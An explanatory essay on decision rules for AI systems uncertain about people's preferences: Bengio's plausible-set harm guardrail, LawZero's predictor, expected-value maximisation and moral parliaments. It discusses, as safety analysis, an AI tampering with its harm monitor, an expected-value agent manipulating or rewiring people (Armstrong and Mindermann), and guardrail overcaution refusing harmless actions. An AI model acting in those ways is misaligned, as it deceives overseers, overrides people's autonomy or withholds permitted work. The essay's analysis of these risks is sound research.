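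Bengio also points out that overlooking a plausible hypothesis is more dangerous than wrongly treating a far-fetched one as plausible. The second mistake may lead the system to turn down a harmless action, but the first may lead it to cause harm with complete confidence. Overlooked hypotheses are also hard to find, because a neural network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability will almost never produce it when sampled.

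### A plausible set with a guarantee

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025) turns this argument into a theorem. It starts with a committee of "wise" humans whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm from some action at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can never be lower than the correct member's, so it is a safe upper bound on the chance of harm.

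Real theories differ in how well they fit the data, so Bengio and colleagues restrict the committee to the plausible ones. They order the theories from most to least probable and fix a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the running total, which is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the theories ahead of it. If $i_n$ is the theory in position $n$ and $D$ is the data so far, the set is

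$$H_\alpha = \Big\{\, i_n \;:\; P(i_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D) \Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, only the most probable theory qualifies. Lowering $\alpha$ lets in more theories, but the set stays finite for any $\alpha$ above 0, even if the full list is infinite.

The theorem about the truth says that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the plausible set forever. The harm bound follows at once. As long as the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm from any action is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set assigns to it:

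$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in H_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid i)$$

A *guardrail* is a check that can block an agent's actions. It computes the right-hand side and rejects the action if the result exceeds a cut-off $C$. The theories are models of the world, but they can also include different interpretations of harm. If each theory assigns harm a probability of 1 when an action's value is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, any cut-off below 1 makes the guardrail equivalent to the unanimity rule.

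The proof uses $W$, which is 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. Unlucky data can raise $W$, but its expected value never rises. Suppose a coin is fair, the prior probability of that theory is 0.1, and the only rival theory is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. $W$ starts at 10. Heads would raise it to 15.4 and tails would lower it to 4.6. Since the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, and the expected value of $W$ after the flip is still 10.

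Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting level, because otherwise an investor could buy the stock, sell it if it reached that level, and make money on average. So there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior. The running total in the definition of the set is at most 1, so a theory whose probability stays above $\alpha$ is always in the set.

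This proof does not require the data to be independent, so it covers an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent data, where the true theory eventually dominates all the others, but that theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

Suppose one theory is that harm is whatever hurts people, and another is that harm is whatever the monitoring system records as hurting people. While the monitoring works, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If we averaged over the theories, their relative weight would depend on the prior. With a small enough $\alpha$, however, both very probably stay in the plausible set, and the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the monitor if tampering counts as harmful under the first theory. An assistant faces the same ambiguity between what its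 user wants and what will make the user click "approve".

### Four hypotheses about the old files

We can see how much depends on $\alpha$ by adding a fourth hypothesis about the old files, that the person wants nothing moved. We treat any value below 0 as harm.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Delete | Archive | Probability ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wants space | 0.59 | 10 | 4 | 0.59 / 0.59 = 1 |
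| 2: mildly wants space | 0.30 | 8 | 3 | 0.30 / 0.89 ≈ 0.337 |
| 3: some files are irreplaceable | 0.10 | −40 | 2 | 0.10 / 0.99 ≈ 0.101 |
| 4: wants nothing moved | 0.01 | −5 | −1 | 0.01 / 1.00 = 0.01 |

A hypothesis belongs to the plausible set if its number in the last column is at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the set contains only hypotheses 1 and 2, and the assistant may delete the files. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the set also contains hypothesis 3, and the assistant may only archive the files or leave them alone. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the set also contains hypothesis 4, and the assistant may only leave the files alone. It then gives up an action with an average value of 3.45 because of a 1% chance of a loss of 1.

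If we treat the present probabilities as the prior for whatever evidence comes next, the theorem gives some guidance on choosing $\alpha$. If hypothesis 3 is true, $\alpha = 0.005$ guarantees a probability of just under 95% that it stays in the set, while $\alpha = 0.05$ guarantees just under 50%. If hypothesis 4 is true, even $\alpha = 0.005$ guarantees just under 50%. These are lower bounds, and the real probabilities may be much higher. The designer does not know which hypothesis is true, so they have to choose $\alpha$ based on the least likely hypothesis that they would want to keep in the set if it were true.

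The set also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis 3 is split into ten hypotheses with a probability of 0.01 each, one for each folder that might hold the irreplaceable files. The highest figure any of them reaches in the last column is about 0.011, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ all ten drop out of the set and the assistant may delete everything, even though there is still a 10% chance that something irreplaceable is on the disk. The theorem remains true, since each of the ten has a smaller prior and requires a smaller $\alpha$, but a designer who chose 0.05 to be cautious would not expect this result.

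### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, like those of slot machines, with unknown rewards. The bandit had 10 arms, each with 10 features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features earned rewards, and an arm's average reward was the number of those features it had. There were $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible lists, and the agent began by treating them all as equally likely. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, but ended early if a reward exceeded a certain level, which made the bandit explode. The researchers made high rewards dangerous to represent cases where profit conflicts with safety.

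They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, each of which rejected any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded the cut-off $C$:

- One used the highest estimate in the plausible set, for various values of $\alpha$.
- One used the bound for independent data, although the data here were not independent.
- One used the average estimate, weighted by the posterior.
- One "cheated" by using the true probability.

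With $\alpha$ close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few arms and the bandit often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail for independent data was about as restrictive as the plausible-set guardrail at low $\alpha$. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at $C = 0.1$, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% risk over the episode.

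These results do not make a strong practical case for the rule. No value of $\alpha$ clearly beat simple averaging, even under ideal conditions, with exact probabilities and the truth always on the list. The theorem also applies here only at very small $\alpha$. Every list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. In a separate test, the highest estimate in the set exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. At large $\alpha$, however, this was mostly true of the less dangerous arms, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true risk of 50%.

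### When the truth is not on the list

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories with any prior probability are that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time. After five more heads than tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first theory. A later run of tails reverses them, and these swings go on forever. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the plausible set will repeatedly shrink to a single wrong theory.

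This problem is especially likely to arise with preferences. If the candidate reward functions form a continuum, each one normally has a prior of exactly zero, and no $\alpha$ is small enough. The robot-control theorem in the previous section required only that a sampled model be close to the truth, but this theorem requires an exact match. One solution is to consider only reward functions that a computer program can express, since programs can be put in a list and each can have a nonzero prior. Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit of a hypothesis's description. A description of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, then has a prior of roughly $2^{-100}$, and a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. With so many hypotheses included, a harmless action may well be harmful according to some odd but simple theory. Bengio and colleagues list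 this overcaution first among their open problems.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an anonymous note from 2026, extends this objection. It argues that to know the true hypothesis is on the list, someone would have to check that the system's model of the world is adequate in every respect that matters for harm, which is more or less the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its ban on text written with language models, so it carries no authority, but its main point follows directly from the theorem's conditions.

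The note overstates what is lost when the true hypothesis is missing. The guardrail can block a harmful action only if some hypothesis in the set predicts enough harm, but that hypothesis need not be the true one. Suppose the owner must keep the old files because of a lawsuit, which the assistant has never considered. Hypothesis 3 still blocks deletion, though for the wrong reason. But suppose archiving means uploading the files to another company's servers, and the owner cares about privacy. None of the first three hypotheses concerns privacy, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the assistant uploads the files. When the true hypothesis is missing, the rule's protection depends on luck and on how varied the hypotheses are.

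Bengio's answer is to make the list of hypotheses as broad as possible. A system that had read all the scientific literature could include every theory that humans have proposed and the data have not refuted, so it would miss only what humans had missed too. This answer is more convincing for physics than for one person's wishes, which nobody may have written down. Computing the probabilities is a further problem. In a forum post that introduced *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that the hard part is obtaining a system that can compute them.

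### LawZero's later work

Bengio now leads scientific research at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. In July 2026, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). *Safety from Honesty* presents a safety case for a system that only predicts and has no goals of its own. It still assumes that a correct model of the world is among the candidates, on the grounds that the candidates can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

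The guardrail, however, now uses a single estimate of the probability of harm, which the predictor forms by weighing all the theories together, instead of looking for the most pessimistic plausible theory. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent. Suppose also that answering is certain to cause harm under one interpretation, which has a probability of 1%, and makes no difference under the others. Answering then raises the overall chance of harm to about 1.1% and the log-odds by about 2.4. If the chance of harm from staying silent were 5%, the same interpretation would raise the log-odds by only about 0.18. An unlikely interpretation is therefore weighed with all the others, whereas a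 guardrail based on the plausible set would have blocked the answer if the set included that interpretation.

The new design keeps Bewley's status quo in the form of silence, which the guardrail compares with every answer. The safety case assumes that silence is the conservative choice and requires a separate analysis where silence is risky. A system that takes actions would need its own safe default.

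The main theorem also addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that causes harm by underestimating risks in a coordinated way. It bounds that probability by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with similar training losses, and the other is a limit on how much training could increase that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, and misreading what a person wants would usually be a mistake of that kind. As of November 2026, none of the three works on LawZero's research page returned to the bound over a plausible set, so the evidence for that version of the rule is still the 2024 theorem and the exploding bandit experiment that accompanied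 it.

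## The case for maximising expected value

LawZero's newer guardrail combines all its theories into a single estimate of harm. The expected-value rule treats preferences in much the same way, by choosing the policy with the highest weighted average value:

$$\max_{p}\; \sum_{i} P_i\, V_i(p)$$

where $P_i$ is the posterior probability of hypothesis $i$. For the old files, deletion is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 40 = 4.4$, archiving is worth 3.5, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. The assistant therefore deletes the files and accepts a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 40.

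If 1,000 owners are in this position and the probabilities are right, always deleting produces a total value of 4,400, compared with 3,500 for always archiving. But deleting also means that 100 owners lose something irreplaceable, and the higher average does not make up for their loss.

### Why take an average?

Expected value changes gradually with the evidence. If hypothesis 1 stays twice as likely as hypothesis 2, deletion has a higher expected value than archiving as long as the probability of hypothesis 3 is below about 11.9%. Above that, archiving has the higher expected value. The assistant would also archive if the loss were −50 instead of −40. Under the unanimity rule, neither the probability nor the size of the loss matters once hypothesis 3 is in the plausible set. Splitting hypothesis 3 into ten hypotheses also leaves the expected value unchanged, but it can change the plausible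 set.

An agent that maximises expected value evaluates inaction like any other option. If a full disk would crash the computer overnight, leaving the files alone gets a negative value. The designer also doesn't have to choose a zero point, because adding 100 to all of hypothesis 3's values adds 10 to every action's average and doesn't change the ranking.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the philosophical version of the rule, which they call *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it, and the rule averages this over the theories, weighted by credence. In one of their examples, Susan has to decide how to use a medicine and is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters morally. Option A is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way.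 B seems the sensible choice because A and C each carry a 50% chance of being extremely wrong, yet neither theory recommends B. A rule that required an option to be permissible under every theory would forbid all three.

Proponents of maximising expected value mainly argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way as uncertainty about facts, for which expected utility is the standard method. In one example, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

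Suppose the assistant in the old files example knows exactly what the owner wants but isn't sure which backups exist. Depending on the backups, deletion has a value of 10, 8 or −40, with the same probabilities as before. There is now only one preference hypothesis, and deletion has an expected value of 4.4 under it, so the unanimity rule permits deletion even though the owner faces the same odds of the same loss. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently has to explain why it matters whether the doubt is about preferences or about backups.

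### Harsanyi's theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the best-known axioms for expected utility. An agent that satisfies them can rank any two options, and its rankings are never circular. Its preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportions. It also treats no outcome as so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Any such agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, but the axioms don't specify how that function relates to the hypotheses about human preferences.

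In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi supplied a link, in a theorem about combining the preferences of a society's members. We can put hypotheses in place of the members. Suppose that each hypothesis ranks gambles by expected value and that the assistant satisfies the axioms. Suppose also that it meets the *Pareto condition*: if every hypothesis ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the assistant. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum, with no negative weights:

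$$U = \sum_i \alpha_i V_i + \beta$$

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Write each option as a list of its values under the hypotheses, such as (10, 8, −40) for deletion. By the Pareto condition, two options with the same list must tie, so the assistant's utility depends only on the list.
2. A coin toss between two options has a list halfway between theirs. Because the assistant maximises expected utility, its own utility for the toss is also halfway. The same holds for any other odds.
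3. The only functions that behave this way for every mixture are weighted sums plus a constant.
4. Raising a value under one hypothesis, with the others unchanged, can't make an option worse, so no weight is negative.

Under both rules, unanimous approval is enough to make an action acceptable, but only the unanimity rule requires it. An assistant that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions has to rank deletion against the default, and it can do so only by using fixed weights.

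The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Using the probabilities as weights is a further step that makes sense only if the hypotheses share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues point to less familiar axioms by Martin Peterson, which start from outcomes that already have numerical values and so support the plain average more directly.

The weights also have to be the same for every action. Szabo and Modgil let a theory's credence vary from action to action, for instance when a firefighting robot lacks the computing power to predict the outcome of one of its options. Suppose archiving is worth 10 under one hypothesis and 2 under another, while compressing is worth 9 and 1, so archiving is better under both. If the hypotheses are weighted 0.1 and 0.9 for archiving but 0.9 and 0.1 for compressing, archiving averages 2.8 and compressing averages 8.2, so compressing is chosen. Szabo and Modgil see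 this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault.

### When beliefs differ too

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely the consequences are. Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* that when people differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes, the Pareto condition generally leads to some form of dictatorship, in which one person's preferences determine the combined ranking.

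The trouble arises when people agree for opposite reasons. Suppose two colleagues share a disk and the assistant could run an unreliable archiving tool. One wants the files to survive and thinks the tool has an 80% chance of saving them. The other wants them gone and thinks the chance is 20%. If each gives 1 to the outcome they want and −1 to the other, both value running the tool at 0.6. But an assistant that weights the colleagues equally and has a single estimate of the tool's reliability values running it at 0, whatever that estimate is, because one colleague's gain is always the other's loss. Unequal weights can fix this case. But if each colleague also cares about something the other is indifferent to, the assistant can satisfy the condition in every case only by giving one of them all the weight.

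An assistant with one owner can mostly avoid this by using its own estimates of what each command will do. The problem returns if it serves several people, or if its hypotheses describe the owner's beliefs as well as wishes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) avoid the dictatorship by applying the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. Society's utilities and beliefs are then weighted sums of the individuals'.

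Giving up the requirement to rank every pair of options, as Bewley did, does not solve the problem. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider a range of beliefs and find some more plausible than others, and shows that a planner who satisfies the Pareto condition must still ignore somebody unless there is one belief that everyone finds most plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves another impossibility, under a mirror image of the Pareto condition, even for people who share the same range of beliefs. Mongin's result is therefore a poor reason to prefer Bewley's approach over averaging. If anything, the evidence favours averaging. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, examined a wide class of preferences and found that consistent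 aggregation was possible only if everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

### One averaged reward function

When the assistant has to settle on a policy and will learn nothing more, it can replace the whole posterior with a single reward function, $\bar r = \sum_i P_i r_i$. Since the hypotheses don't affect which states a policy reaches, the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter:

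$$\sum_i P_i V_i(p) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_i P_i\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \;=\; V_{\bar r}(p)$$

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves the same thing for an agent that minimises its average shortfall from the best policy under each reward function. The best policy's value doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent should choose.

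The spread of opinion therefore has no effect on what the assistant does. It acts the same way whether it is certain that deletion is worth 4.4, sees a one-in-ten chance of losing 40, or is evenly split between a gain of 1,008.8 and a loss of 1,000. This no longer holds if the assistant can learn more before it finishes, which is why it may be worth asking the owner first.

The averaged reward function depends on the prior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli trace to that paper a prior that gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. They show that this prior favours some behaviours over others, although it looks neutral, and they construct priors without this bias. If the expert acts optimally, the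 averaged reward under their prior is 1 for whatever the expert did in a state and 0 for the alternatives, so an agent that plans with it mostly repeats the expert's actions. In states the expert never visited, every action gets the same reward. An agent using this average would therefore have no reason to avoid the lava in *Inverse Reward Design*, because the lava would get the same reward as any other unfamiliar terrain.

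### The need for a common unit

Like maximin, the expected-value rule depends on the units of utility used for each hypothesis. Multiplying hypothesis 3's numbers by ten changes deletion's average from 4.4 to −31.6 and archiving's from 3.5 to 5.3. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't determine which version to use, because they leave the unit of each utility function arbitrary. Some philosophers conclude that comparing units across moral theories is meaningless.

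MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would also rule out comparisons that seem possible. For example, two utilitarian theories might differ only in whether animals count. Saving a human life naturally seems to have the same value on both, which gives them a common unit. Something similar may work for one person's preferences. If the owner would give 10 hours of work for the extra space under hypothesis 1 and 40 hours to get the files back under hypothesis 3, hours can serve as the unit.

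For theories that offer no such basis, they propose *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) before taking the weighted average. This gives equally probable theories equal influence. They prefer it to Ted Lockhart's method, which treats all theories' best options as equally good and their worst options as equally bad. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If Lockhart's method is applied across all possible decisions, it treats one lie as being as bad as that outcome, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

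Equalising the variances does not make the assistant more careful with the old files. Across the three options, the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are about 4.1, 3.3 and 19.3 for hypotheses 1, 2 and 3. Dividing each hypothesis's values by its own standard deviation gives deletion an average of 1.98 and archiving 0.87. Deletion beat archiving by about a quarter before the rescaling, and now scores more than twice as high because the rescaling shrinks the loss of 40.

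If the owner really does have more to lose under hypothesis 3, this throws away the information that matters. MacAskill and colleagues object to normalising comparable theories for the same reason. In their example, equalising the ranges of the two utilitarian theories cuts the value of 100 humans from 100 to 20 on the theory that also counts 800 animals. They therefore reserve variance voting for incomparable theories. Variance voting also requires a weight for each option, since otherwise listing two ways of deleting the files as separate options would change the variances.

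### Improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes

Suppose the assistant gives a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that deleting the files has a value of −10 million. The average value of deleting them falls by 10, to −5.6, so the assistant archives them. An equally improbable value of +10 million would raise the average to 14.4. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. MacAskill and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but he has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the average value of lying is minus infinity.

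We could accept the result. If the figures are right, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million is as bad as a certain loss of 10, and the real worry is whether anyone can estimate such a small probability. Accepting the result is much harder when the stakes are infinite. As MacAskill and colleagues note, Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which *failing* to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so the rule no longer yields any recommendation.

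Bounding the values removes the problem more directly. If all values must lie between −100 and 100, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can move the average by only about 0.0001. But bounded theories can make the best choice depend on irrelevant facts about the past, and they imply bizarre choices near the bound. Setting the bound also requires a common unit again.

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that everyone faces the problem of fanaticism, because it also arises under purely factual uncertainty. There is some chance, for example, that an infinitely good heaven awaits only those who go to church. They expect whatever solves the problem there to work for moral uncertainty too. They also suggest that Doug could compare the theories by assuming that they agree on how much a lie matters, instead of how much a life matters. The rule then favours lying if his credence in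 utilitarianism on this scale is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in the ban on lying. This gives the intuitive answer in a strange way, because the result depends on two views that Doug finds improbable, and the view he finds most likely can only break a tie.

A unanimity rule that drops very unlikely hypotheses doesn't have this problem, but it also ignores a real one-in-a-million danger, however large.

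### Overriding people

An agent that maximises expected value may have a reason to change people so that their preferences are easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this argument in an appendix to their main result, that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make. It goes like this:

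1. The agent can leave a person alone or override them, through manipulation, drugs or even brain surgery. After an override, the person perfectly pursues a reward function $R^a$ that the agent has chosen.
2. The agent considers two hypotheses. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the person's original reward function $R$ is still the right measure after an override. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the new one is.
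3. If the person is perfectly rational, leaving them alone yields $V^*_R$, the highest value possible under $R$.
4. Overriding them yields $\varepsilon V^*_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon)V_R^{\pi^a}$, where $\pi^a$ is the policy that is best for $R^a$.
5. If the agent chooses $R^a = R$, this equals $V^*_R$, so the agent can always break even. It can do better with a new goal that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old one.
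6. A real person isn't perfectly rational, so leaving them alone yields less than $V^*_R$. The agent then gains just by turning them into a perfect pursuer of $R$.

Suppose a rational person gets 10 by their own standards and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The agent could give them a new goal worth 100, but they would then get only 9.5 by their original standards. The weighted average is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 = 10.405$, which is more than 10, so the agent overrides them. Now suppose that another person with the same preferences makes mistakes and gets only 8. Making that person perfectly rational would raise this to 10, a gain of 2.

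The easy new goal is a case of fanaticism, and Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to Pascal's wager. Tighter bounds on the values would weaken that part of the argument. But the gain from making someone rational doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so the agent would have the same incentive even if it knew exactly what the person wanted. Maximising expected value gives inaction no special standing, which is an advantage when a disk is about to fill up, but here it means that leaving someone alone is just another option with a lower score.

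The best reply is that $R$ leaves something out. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not capture mental integrity or self-determination. Most people would hate to have a machine rewire them, even for their own good, and a reward function that included this aversion would subtract a penalty for every override. A penalty above 2 would protect the person who makes mistakes if the agent were sure the penalty applied, but if the agent gave that only a 5% probability, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

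Suppose the unanimity rule sets each threshold at the value of leaving the person alone. The agent then may not give the rational person the easy new goal, because doing so would yield 9.5 under the original reward function, below the threshold of 10. It may still make the other person perfectly rational, because that is an improvement under both hypotheses in the argument. The rule forbids this too only if the plausible set includes a hypothesis under which being overridden reduces value by more than 2. Even a 5% probability for that hypothesis is enough, as long as it stays in the set.

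## The case for a moral parliament

An AI following the expected-value rule would delete the old files, which the unanimity rule forbids. A moral parliament is meant to give an improbable hypothesis some real influence without a veto. Each hypothesis gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates can make deals before they vote.

### Delegates who believe in a lottery

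The philosopher Nick Bostrom had the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He described it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. In his version, the delegates represent moral theories.

Ordinary majority voting would make most of the delegates' bargaining pointless. In a parliament of 100 delegates for the old files, 60 represent hypothesis 1, 30 represent hypothesis 2 and 10 represent hypothesis 3. The 90 delegates for hypotheses 1 and 2 all want deletion, so they have no reason to offer the other 10 anything. Bostrom's solution is to have the delegates bargain in the false belief that each vote will be settled by a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord call the lottery *proportional-chances voting* and keep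 the deception. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice it, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

Suppose the disk holds nine folders of logs and one of photographs. For each of the 90 delegates, deleting a folder of logs is worth 10 and deleting the photographs is worth 5. For each of the other ten, deleting a folder of logs is worth −1 and deleting the photographs is worth −40. Without a deal, every folder has a 90% chance of deletion, so each majority delegate expects a total of 85.5 and each minority delegate expects −44.1. The minority could offer to vote for deleting all the logs if the majority votes to keep the photographs. The totals are then 90 and −9, so both sides gain. If the delegates had known that the majority always wins, the 90 would have deleted everything, for a total of 95 each.

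Bostrom gives the example of a person who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. This person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates concede other issues to get their way on the one they care about most.

The parliament can also reach a decision when the unanimity rule permits nothing. No dish is permissible under all of Kira's moral views, and the pork pie is the best choice under her most probable view. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably order the lentil curry instead. Few delegates would rank it first, but none would strongly object to it, whereas 60 out of 100 would strongly oppose the pork pie.

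A hypothesis's influence in the parliament depends on its probability, not on the size of its stakes. If the loss under hypothesis 3 were 40 million instead of 40, its delegates would care far more about this decision but would still have only ten votes. So a hypothesis can't dominate the decision just because its stakes are extreme, and nobody has to find a common unit for comparing stakes across hypotheses.

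### Nash bargaining

Newberry and Ord do not specify which deal the delegates would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already tried to make this precise by dropping the votes and using a standard solution from economics, named after the mathematician John Nash. In the notation used so far, their version chooses the policy $p$ that achieves

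$$\max_{p}\; \prod_i \big(V_i(p) - d_i\big)^{P_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the value under hypothesis $i$ of the *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the delegates can't agree. A policy is a candidate only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point under every hypothesis. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the gains, $\sum_i P_i \ln(V_i(p) - d_i)$, so raising the gain under a hypothesis from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 10 to 20.

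Multiplying all of hypothesis 3's numbers by ten multiplies every policy's product by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to them doesn't change the choice either, because the constant cancels out in the subtraction. Listing the same hypothesis twice and dividing its probability between the two copies also has no effect, since $x^a x^b = x^{a+b}$.

A majority vote deletes the old files by 90 to 10. Proportional-chances voting, if the lottery is actually held, deletes them with probability 0.9 and archives them with probability 0.1. The delegates can't improve on this by bargaining, since 90 of them want deletion to be as likely as possible and the other 10 want the opposite. Nash bargaining, with leaving the files alone as the disagreement point, archives them for certain.

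It leaves no chance of deletion because any such chance lowers the weighted product of the delegates' gains. If the files are deleted with probability $q$ and archived otherwise, the gains over leaving them alone are $4 + 6q$, $3 + 5q$ and $2 - 42q$. Raising $q$ from 0 to 0.01 increases the first gain by 1.5% and the second by about 1.7%, but cuts the third by 21%. Weighting these changes by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives roughly 0.9 + 0.5 − 2.1, which is negative. The product falls from 3.42 to 3.39, and it keeps falling until it reaches zero at $q = 1/21$.

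If hypothesis 3 were less likely, the bargain would include some risk. If hypothesis 1 remains twice as likely as hypothesis 2, this begins when the probability of hypothesis 3 drops below about 6.9%. At 1%, the AI would delete the files about 4% of the time under the bargain. It would never delete them more than one time in 21, because above that rate hypothesis 3's expected gain would be negative.

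The unanimity rule imposes the same limit on expected values when every threshold is the value of leaving the files alone. With leaving the files alone as the disagreement point, Nash bargaining is a version of the unanimity rule in which the further objective $g$ is the weighted product of the gains. When $g$ was the average value, the solution to the linear program was the gamble with a 1/21 chance of deletion, but when $g$ is the product, the solution is archiving.

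### How good are the compromises?

Newberry and Ord argue that maximizing expected value is a bad way to find compromises. Suppose one option is worth 10 under one theory and 0 under another, a second has these values reversed, and a third is worth 4 under both. The third option never has the highest expected value, whatever credences we give the theories and however we scale their units, although it may be the only option that is tolerable under both. Newberry and Ord think a moral parliament could choose it.

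A Nash bargain would not choose it if the delegates can use lotteries. A coin toss between the two extreme options has an expected value of 5 under each theory, which is more than 4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious weakness. They describe James, who is torn between giving to fight poverty and to improve animal welfare, and would like to split his budget. Nash bargaining can justify the split, but by its standard, tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget is just as good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin.

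They tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value, mainly because of this problem and because the result depends on how one divides up decisions. They noted that the best reason to resist this conclusion is that bargaining is less vulnerable to fanaticism, although not immune to it. Their verdict was milder in the 2024 journal version, where they judged bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, as quoted in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025).

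### Giving every delegate a veto

Newberry and Ord point out that many other methods correspond to parliaments with different rules. Expected value is a parliament in which delegates score every option, without deals or tactical voting, and the option with the highest total wins. The unanimity rule is one in which every delegate has a veto, so one delegate can block an action as effectively as 90 can.

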